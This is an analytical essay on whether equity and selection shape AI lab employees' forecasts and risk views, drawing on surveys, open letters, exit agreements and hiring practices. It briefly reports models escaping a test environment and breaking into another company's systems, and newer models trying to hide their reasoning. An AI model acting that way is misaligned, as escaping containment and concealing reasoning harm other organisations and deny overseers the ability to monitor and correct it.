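| Superforecasters | 55 | 26% | 54% | 15% | 10–28% |
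| Public | 706 | 28% | 49% | 20% | 15–29% |

In both surveys, the group that includes company staff thought rapid progress more likely than the other experts did. In the LEAP results, its median was 8 points above the computer scientists' median, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. However, the group also includes policy researchers, who outnumbered industry staff by about three to two in the panel's first three rounds and may account for much of the difference. They work mainly at think tanks and research institutes and do not receive lab stock as pay.

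### A wider gap on economic growth

The groups disagreed more about how rapid progress would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues asked participants to assume the rapid scenario had come true and to forecast annual growth in US output in the years before 2050. The median economist forecast 3.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%. When the LEAP panel answered the same question, economists forecast 4.0% and AI experts 6.0%.

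The computer scientists on the LEAP panel forecast growth of 5.5%, close to the AI experts' figure. For the years before 2030, they gave the highest growth forecast of any group, at 5.0%, compared with 4.0% for AI experts and 3.0% for economists. More than half of the panel's computer scientists were professors in 2025. Some may own AI shares or consult for AI companies, but most do not depend on a lab for their pay. An incentive effect might appear in growth forecasts, since growth matters to shareholders at least as much as the speed of progress does, but the simplest reading is that people who study AI expect more from it than economists do. Lab staff would have brought that professional difference with them when they were hired.

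How fast people expect AI to advance also explains little of the disagreement over growth. Karger and colleagues found that only about 4% of the variation in AI experts' forecasts for 2050 depended on which scenario for AI progress comes true. Roughly 65% was uncertainty within individual forecasters' own answers, and 31% was disagreement between forecasters who were imagining the same kind of scenario. Asking lab staff only when they expect powerful AI to arrive could therefore miss most of what they disagree about.

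### Interviews with lab researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

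This result does not necessarily contradict the larger surveys. Field and colleagues interviewed actual frontier lab researchers, and they asked about runaway self-improvement, where views may differ more than they do about general progress by 2030. But how they found participants could have created some of the divide. They invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers that attacked or defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, and others through workshops, professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Academics who publish on the subject may have stronger opinions than a typical professor, and seven lab researchers are too few to represent the thousands who work at labs.

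Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so the divide is also not simply about optimism.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best systems for AI research to themselves. If that happens, lab employees' inside information could widen the gap even if none of them owned shares.

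### Estimates of catastrophe

Surveys provide much less evidence on whether lab staff are less worried about disaster. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which did not set out to sample lab staff. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is above that median, although he was describing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, a slightly different event.

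Who chooses to respond can affect a survey's results far more than a typical difference between professions. The same paper describes a similar question put to attendees of a public event on the subject at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the event began was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but people who seek out a discussion of AI risk are unlike those who do not. The few lab employees who agree to answer a survey about AI's future could also differ from colleagues who decline.

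Two surveys published in 2021 are mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and nearly all of Anthropic's hiring. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers, and Bensinger polled people working on AI risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared industry with academia more directly in 2025, in a UK-led survey of about 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, and the share was similar in both groups. This is evidence against a large general difference between company and university researchers. But the question only shows which worry researchers rank first, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also found their participants through published research, so they would have missed lab staff who do not publish.

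Familiarity with AI safety research may also explain differences in concern about AI risk. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, the participants who knew least about that research were also the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them. Either way, comparing employers could be misleading. Anthropic's early staff, for example, would probably know the arguments better than a typical computer scientist and might be more worried for that reason, regardless of how their stock affected their views.

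According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Field's survey also included a question about when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with four possible answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. He broke down the responses by career. This is a useful start, but the question does not cover whether someone's own employer should stop alone.

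The LEAP panel has since produced more detailed estimates of risk, though the published figures combine all experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

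These numbers show how a disagreement about the speed of AI progress can look like a disagreement about safety. For example, two people might accept both figures and, for simplicity, consider only those two scenarios. If one thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, their overall risk estimate is 4%. If the other thinks there is a 75% chance, theirs is 8%. The second estimate is twice as high, even though they agree about how dangerous AI would be in each scenario.

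If lab staff expected faster progress than outsiders did but gave the same estimate of overall risk, they would have to see AI as safer than outsiders do at a given speed of progress. A survey that asked only about overall risk would miss this difference, which an incentive effect or confidence in one's colleagues might produce. None of these surveys has published separate answers from lab staff to a question about risk at a given speed.

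### Forecasts and outcomes

If lab staff do expect faster progress than other experts, they might be biased or they might know more. Events since 2025 help distinguish these possibilities, because several LEAP questions now have an answer or nearly have one.

| Forecast | When the panel answered | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solution published in September 2026 |
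| Best AI score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026 |
| Best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

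The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and only one had been solved when the panel answered. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Only about one expert in ten had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 above 44.5%. Some of the doubters cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Others argued that current AI could not produce the deep new ideas these problems demand.

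The other results also came early. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the fourth tier of FrontierMath. The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It is weaker evidence because GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving just five of 15 problems. The forecast of software tasks comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The outcome almost matched the panel's year-end figure more than seven months before the end of the year.

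On these measures, people who expected fast progress were more accurate than the typical expert. If lab staff were among them, their view may have reflected better knowledge. But the published results do not show that industry staff made more accurate forecasts than other experts. Murphy and colleagues found that every group of experts gave broadly similar answers to the Millennium Prize question. They plan to score the groups separately as more questions are settled.

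The experts' reasons show how they treated a claim from an insider with a financial interest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might have the result within a year or a year and a half. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited him. Those who gave low ones mostly left him out or dismissed such statements, and one complained of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". A rival lab published its solution about two months after that year and a half ended, so in this case the experts who disregarded Hassabis did worse.

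Other predictions by company leaders have failed. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as writing in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. They also cite Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), but his forecast has more than three years left. Leaders have therefore been more accurate about some technical advances than about AI's effects on the world.

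Ordinary staff may expect slower AI progress than their chief executives do. Leo Gao, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, has remarked that typical lab staff underpredict AI progress. If he is right, their equity has not made them overestimate its pace. They could still expect faster progress than outsiders, who also underpredicted it. His remark is one insider's impression, and none of these surveys has tested it by scoring lab staff's forecasts separately.

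People who correctly predict how fast AI will progress can still be wrong about how dangerous it is. Murphy and colleagues describe an earlier forecasting project in which people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their long-term beliefs.

### Equity and earlier beliefs

None of these surveys reports what its respondents owned or what they believed before they were hired. A new Google DeepMind employee with a little Alphabet stock and an early Anthropic employee with $100 million in options would both count as industry respondents. Even a much larger survey of this kind could not separate the effect of incentives from the effect of selection.

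The surveys take some care to get honest answers. The LEAP organisers offer prizes for accurate forecasts, calculated so that people do best by reporting the probability they believe. This should reduce the difference between stated and held beliefs on questions that are settled within a few years. It can do little for estimates of extinction, because no one could collect a prize if extinction happened.

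LEAP's greatest advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Both groups therefore moved towards the labs' views in about nine months, even though the institute had chosen the superforecasters for their accuracy and not for any connection to AI. If a professor on the panel took a job at a lab, the organisers would have her forecasts from before and after. They would need to compare any change with this general rise before attributing it to the job.

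## What lab staff say and sign in public

Surveys have reached only a few dozen lab employees. Far more have taken public positions by signing open letters, posting on social media or talking to reporters. These statements are direct evidence of what employees say they believe but weaker evidence of what they actually believe, because people speaking in public think about how employers, colleagues and customers will react.

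### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that could take over AI research. They warned that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

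The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause", but that they are worried and want the option later.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62 and other companies 18. The count rose to 1,273 on 30 July (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026), and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. About 86% of those 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the names before publication.

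The signatories did not all want the same thing, so a count of signatures hides differences in their views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because planning is better than panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

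### Signing rates and stakes

Anthropic had the most signatories, and its staff signed at the highest rate. Calculating the rates takes some care because the labs were hiring quickly.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Employees in late July (estimate) | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,000–4,200 | about 13% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500–6,100 | 5–7% |
| Google | 191 | more than 180,000 in the whole group | about 0.1% |
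| Meta | 62 | tens of thousands in the whole group | about 0.1% |

Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in mid-May, according to Palazzolo (2026, *Anthropic*), and about 5,300 at the end of September, according to the company's filing. Steady growth between those dates would put the headcount at about 4,200 on 28 July. The data company TrueUp lists 4,000. Using the September headcount would lower the signing rate to 10%, and using the May one would raise it to 18%.

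OpenAI's headcount is less certain. Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026) puts it at roughly 4,500 in mid-July, but Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives that number as the starting point of a plan to hire about 12 people a day and reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI kept to that plan, it had about 6,100 employees by late July and its signing rate was 5.4%. Anthropic's rate is higher under every combination of these figures.

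The rates for Google and Meta are not comparable with the other two because signatories came from all over both companies, including a security chief at Google Cloud and an engineer in Meta's virtual reality division. The signing rate among the two companies' AI researchers must be much higher than 0.1%, but few signatories named their division. If Google DeepMind has at least 5,000 staff, its rate was below 4% even if all 191 Google signatories worked there.

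Anthropic's staff also had very large stakes. The $232 billion that Fore reports for November is based on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May, the same stake would be worth about $149 billion, or an average of $37 million for each of 4,000 employees. This estimate is rough because it assumes employees held the same fraction of the company in July as in November.

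No comparable total is available for OpenAI's staff. According to Sacra, a research company, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and current and former employees have sold roughly $7 billion of stock at that valuation, less than 1% of the company. If both labs had given employees the same fraction of their shares, and OpenAI had 4,500 employees, the average stake would have been about a quarter larger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Employees at Google and Meta generally have smaller stakes, and the value of their stock depends largely on advertising.

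The company whose staff probably had the most to lose from a slowdown also had the highest signing rate. If equity alone determined what lab staff say about AI, that company's rate should have been the lowest.

### Why comparing companies cannot settle the matter

A pattern across companies can reverse within each of them. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume that what holds for groups also holds for the individuals in them. In this invented example, employees with large stakes are much less likely to sign than their colleagues at both labs, yet the lab with more of them has the higher signing rate:

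| Invented lab | Staff with large stakes | Share of them who sign | Staff with small stakes | Share of them who sign | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 2,000 | 8% | 2,000 | 18% | 13% |
| Lab B | 500 | 2% | 4,000 | 8% | 7% |

Something other than equity makes everyone at Lab A more willing to sign. At the real Anthropic, several things could have had the same effect. Many of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and its chief executive and several other co-founders signed. On 4 June, it had also become the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Four companies are too few to separate these influences from the effect of how large employees' stakes are.

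Comparing individuals would be more informative. The public list gives names, employers and some job titles, so a researcher could work out when many signatories joined. But the labs would have to supply the size of each person's original equity grant, and the researcher would need the same information about colleagues who did not sign. The 267 anonymous signatories would be missing from any such study unless the organisers helped.

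### Signing with the employer's approval

Most employees probably risked very little by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, because signers at Anthropic and OpenAI were agreeing with their employers. Both companies officially endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

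Shareholders could also easily support the request. The signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is a reason for each lab to continue until the others agree to stop. A statement from employees that their own lab should stop first would be a much better test of the incentive explanation.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a similar warning in May 2023. As Time reported, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing did not commit them to anything, and all three kept building more powerful models. They may still have been sincere, since a person can believe both that AI is dangerous and that a careful company should build it.

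Lab employees sometimes sign letters without their employers' approval. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the later total at nearly 1,000, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. By comparison, *Pacing the Frontier* had 521 signatories from the same two companies on its first day. Employer approval is therefore not the main reason lab staff sign.

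That letter is still a weak test of how equity affects employees' beliefs. Military contracts are a small part of either company's business, so losing them would hardly have affected the value of employees' stock. The letter also concerned how governments should use AI, and people who agree about that can still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

The anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are harder to interpret. Anonymous signatories get no public credit for seeming responsible, so their motives are more likely to be sincere. But nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, even though the employers of the two largest groups of signatories had endorsed the statement. Some may have signed before they knew of the endorsement, and others may have feared unwelcome attention or trouble with a future employer. If people were that cautious about a mild and popular request,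 some who hold more radical views are probably keeping them private.

Most lab employees did not sign, including about 87% of Anthropic's staff. That is poor evidence that they disagreed, because the count comes from the first day and many people never sign open letters.

### Senior staff and concern about extinction

In September 2026, two senior Anthropic researchers went much further than the July statement. After a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest at the race between labs, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that he agreed with Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system, or making sure it does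 what people intend.

His estimate is high even among people who worry about AI. The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 5%, even though the question covered a broader set of outcomes and had no ten-year limit.

Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

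The posts are hard to dismiss as advertising because of their timing. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, reportedly as early as the following month and at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and both men presumably owned stock. A research leader's admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligent AI is unlikely to attract investors. The posts are therefore better evidence of sincere belief than a signature on a statement the employer supports.

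Marks's remark that senior staff are more worried than junior staff bears most directly on equity, because senior staff usually own more of it, and at Anthropic the differences are very large. If equity made people less worried and nothing else differed between the two groups, senior staff would be less worried than junior staff.

He was giving an impression and published no figures, but even if he is right, several explanations fit:

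- **When people joined.** Anthropic had about 300 employees in December 2023, fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026. More than 80% of its staff therefore arrived in under two years. Comparing senior with junior employees largely means comparing people who joined a small lab with a reputation for worrying about AI with people who joined one of the world's most valuable companies.
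- **What they see.** Senior researchers may know more about unreleased models and failed safety tests. This would be an inside information effect.
- **Who gets promoted.** A lab that takes pride in its concern about safety may promote people who share it.
- **Who feels free to talk.** A team leader with $100 million can risk annoying the company more easily than a new hire with a mortgage and four years of vesting ahead. Junior staff could be just as worried and say less about it.

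The last explanation also exposes a weakness in the simple incentive account, which assumes that a larger stake always creates more pressure. Another $10 million changes life far more for somebody with $1 million than for somebody with $200 million. The pressure could be strongest among employees in the middle, who are rich on paper but have not sold enough shares to be secure.

Equity could also have lowered every employee's estimate of the risk without removing the pattern Marks describes. Suppose that without equity, early employees would have put the risk at 40% and recent ones at 15%, and that equity lowered those estimates by 15 and 2 percentage points respectively. The early employees would still say 25% and the recent ones 13%. Marks's observation counts against the idea that equity is the main reason lab staff differ from one another, but equity may still affect what they believe.

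### What staff tell reporters

Two months later, on 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). In it, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies said many employees no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders expected researchers to find a solution, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

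In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

Marks and these employees may both be right, since a senior researcher is not necessarily an executive. Executives have some of the largest stakes in a lab and the most responsibility for its revenue, so they may be less worried than the senior researchers just below them. Or they may be equally worried but unable to show it while reassuring customers and investors. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is not obviously lower than Hubinger's, although they were estimating different events. Employees can only guess at their executives' beliefs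 from the decisions they observe.

The Axios sources are not a representative sample. Anthropic and OpenAI together had at least 9,800 employees, so two dozen people would be about a quarter of 1% of their staff, and some of the sources worked at neither company. Satisfied employees have little reason to call a reporter, and reporters look for people with something alarming to say. Mills writes "many" without giving a number. Her report shows that serious doubts exist inside both labs, but not how common they are.

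Still, these people could speak more freely anonymously than in an open letter, and few of them can have expected to profit from speaking. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a week, and employees could not yet sell most of theirs. The sources said their concern came from what researchers had seen in the newest models, including attempts by the models to hide their reasoning. For at least some insiders, then, inside information seems to increase worry about AI, and owning stock has not offset it.

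### Exit agreements at OpenAI

Equity can affect what employees say publicly without changing what they believe. In May 2024, for example, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. This threat was unusual because at most companies, employees who resign give up only unvested stock. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed.

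Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. The company removed the provision and told former employees that it would not enforce the promises most of them had made.

While the agreements were in force, silence from former OpenAI staff was very weak evidence of what they thought. Outsiders and current employees could both have mistaken the lack of criticism for a sign that people who left were satisfied with the company's approach to safety, and current employees could have become more confident in the company as a result.

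Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign away his right to speak. He expected to lose equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth, though he ultimately kept it. Someone willing to give up that much almost certainly means what he says. His case also shows how misleading the public record was, because only people willing to lose a lot of money could add to it.

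In June 2024, soon after OpenAI dropped the threat, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The timing fits the idea that the agreements had been suppressing criticism. But the letter might have appeared anyway, because two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI had resigned in May, and one had publicly criticized the company's priorities.

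### The letter demanding Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives the company's headcount as about 770, so at least 90% signed. Altman was back in charge within a week.

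People often cite the letter as proof that money drives lab employees. OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. If financial incentives drove employees, almost everyone would sign, and they would sincerely come to see the board as reckless, since that conclusion protected their savings.

Self-selection would also explain the letter. People who distrusted Altman or thought OpenAI was moving too fast had reasons not to join, and some employees who came to hold these views had already left, including the founders of Anthropic. Those who remained had mostly chosen to work for Altman on the products he wanted to build. They would probably have objected to his removal even if they had owned no stock, especially since the board explained so little.

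Most of OpenAI's recent hires signed the letter. Pasricha reports that the company had 375 employees in February 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since then. No more than about 70 employees declined to sign. Even if all of them were recent hires, at least 325 of the 395 newcomers, or 82%, signed.

Most of those newcomers probably had little or nothing to sell. Technology companies commonly vest no equity during an employee's first year, and they often limit tender offers to people who have held their stock for some time. Cash from the pending sale therefore probably doesn't explain most of their signatures. But their unvested grants would be worth much more if OpenAI survived, so they may still have had a financial motive. Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

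Signing this letter did not always show what the signer thought of Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it three days after voting to remove him. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had written the board a 52-page memo criticising Altman and had considered Altman's removal for at least a year.

Pressure from colleagues may explain some of the other signatures. One employee told Business Insider that long-serving staff, who had the most equity at stake, drafted the letter and phoned others late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. If that account is right, money may have motivated the organisers, while many of the people they called may have signed out of loyalty, conviction or reluctance to be the only one who refused.

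## Who joins, who is hired and who leaves

Everyone who signed these letters had already taken a job at a lab. Selection begins earlier, when people decide where to apply and companies decide whom to hire, and it continues as some employees quit. The evidence on each stage is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that labs attract people with quite different motives and that the mix of motives at Anthropic has probably changed as the company has grown.

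### Why people join

In its early years, Anthropic mainly attracted people who worried about AI. Nolan reports that it had a safety team before it had a product. Many of its first employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. When seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, few recruits can have expected to own tens of millions of dollars in stock, so money was a weaker reason to apply than it is today.

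Some people still join because they are worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who studied large-scale risks at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in 2025 even though he thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of "some responsible or positive practice" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Their messages would be useful evidence if somebody collected them, but they could not show whether the practice mattered more than pay, because Amodei suggests what to write.

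Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews lab researchers off the record, describes a different motive for joining. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode she recorded with Qureshi in June 2026, she said many people in AI believe that anyone without equity in a frontier lab will have no economic power in the future. She had talked to many young workers in Silicon Valley who sought lab jobs specifically because they feared being trapped in a "permanent underclass". A friend doing a computer science doctorate at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and go to the labs.

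Sun admits that the idea of a permanent underclass is partly an edgy joke and that most people do not literally believe in it. The Berkeley story is second-hand, and students may also go to the labs because universities cannot match their computing power. Still, her account fits Amodei's reported concern that newer employees are joining for the wrong reasons.

Recruits who fear a future without equity would already expect fast progress when they arrive, because the fear makes little sense if AI won't affect most jobs for decades. But they may still think AI is dangerous. According to Sun, it is not unusual for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%. When she asks why they build it anyway, the most common answer is that the benefits, such as an end to disease, are worth the risk. Others say that somebody will build it even if they don't, so they might as well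 help it go better and own a share. She also notes that many "doomers", a term Silicon Valley's start-up investors use as an insult, work at frontier labs.

Selection can therefore favour people who are worried, hopeful or mainly interested in the money, and one lab can attract all three. It also changes who remains outside the labs. Sun has seen many independent writers and policy thinkers leave that work for jobs at labs. If those who leave expect faster progress than those who stay independent, each hire makes the remaining outsiders more sceptical on average, and hiring widens the gap by changing both groups.

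The mix probably depends on the year of hire. Fore reported that Anthropic was advertising more than 500 jobs in August 2026, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. A salesperson doesn't need an opinion about extinction to do the job well. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

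Rapid hiring can quickly change a company's average opinion. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Suppose the first 1,000 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, the next 4,300 put it at 15%, and nobody leaves or changes their mind. The average falls from 30% to about 18%. Someone who surveyed the staff at both dates would see this fall alongside a sharp rise in the stock's value, and could easily conclude that the stock had caused it.

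### How large the selection effect might be

AI Impacts has tried to estimate how strongly selection affects experts' forecasts. It argues that people who are hopeful about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and that those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialise in building it. These specialists, known as AGI researchers, would then tend to predict that it will arrive early for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

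To estimate the size of the selection effect, AI Impacts compared public predictions from a dataset that MIRI had assembled. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than people outside AI. AI Impacts treated these gaps as probable upper limits on the selection effect, because other likely causes, such as wishful thinking, would also make insiders' dates earlier.

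AI Impacts recognises that expertise could undermine that reasoning. If knowing more about AI made people expect later dates, the effect of selection could be larger than the gap. For example, selection might move AGI researchers' forecasts 25 years earlier while expertise moved them five years later, leaving a gap of 20 years.

AI Impacts also argues that most of the bias lies in the smaller group. Suppose one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, and their average forecast is 20 years earlier than everyone else's. A survey of only the AGI researchers would then give an average 18 years earlier than the average for all AI researchers, while a survey that left them out would give one only two years later.

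The data are old and sparse, with only 13 statements made since 2000 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, six by futurists and six by everyone else. The recent surveys show nothing close to a two-decade gap, and company staff and other experts in them made similar forecasts for 2030. The argument also depends on the average opinion being unbiased. But AI has since reached several milestones years before the typical expert expected, so if the field attracted people who expected fast progress, they may have been right.

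### Anthropic's interview question

Screening is hard to study because companies rarely explain why they reject people. The best evidence concerns Anthropic's question about how candidates would feel if a safety decision made its stock worthless. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. Some applicants remember being asked about a collapse in the stock, while others remember a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but no fixed script.

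Co-founder Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one", but two former employees told Mills that it did not originally include this question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site where employees discuss their workplaces, show that interviewers were asking the question in 2025. Most of Anthropic's current staff joined in 2025 or 2026 and could have been asked some version of it, but nobody outside the company knows how many were.

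Almost nothing is known about how the answers affect hiring. The candidate who admitted on Blind that they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero added that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", but one interviewer's reaction doesn't show how hiring decisions are made. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the screening works. To check, someone would need to compare the answers of successful and rejected candidates, then see whether those hired later acted as they had said they would.

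If the question works, it selects for willingness to lose the money, which a candidate could have whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%. People who don't mind losing their stock would also have less reason to deceive themselves to protect it, so effective screening would weaken any effect of equity on the beliefs of those who pass. However, a candidate loses nothing by saying they would accept the loss of shares they don't own yet. The same person might feel very differently two years later, with $10 million of vested stock and a new house.

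Coaching makes the question less useful. Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private preparation. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-preparation company, told Bloomberg that the cost makes sense if "now your salary goes up by $200,000". The answer Anthropic wants is also easy to guess, since the interview overview on its careers page mentions the company's "mission" six times.

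Suppose half of 100 candidates care mainly about the mission and half mainly about money. Without coaching, 45 of the mission-motivated candidates and 15 of the money-motivated ones pass the interview, so three-quarters of those who pass care mainly about the mission. The people who care most about money also have the strongest reason to pay for coaching. If coaching raises the number of money-motivated candidates who pass to 40, the mission-motivated share falls to 53%, hardly better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

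Anthropic's policy on offers may be more useful to researchers than the interview. Mills reports that the company does not negotiate pay, so candidates who are especially confident in its future should have little chance to bargain for more stock. The size of initial grants should therefore depend less on recruits' beliefs than it would at a company that negotiates.

### How much departures can change the average

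Enough people leave labs for departures to affect the views of those who remain. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

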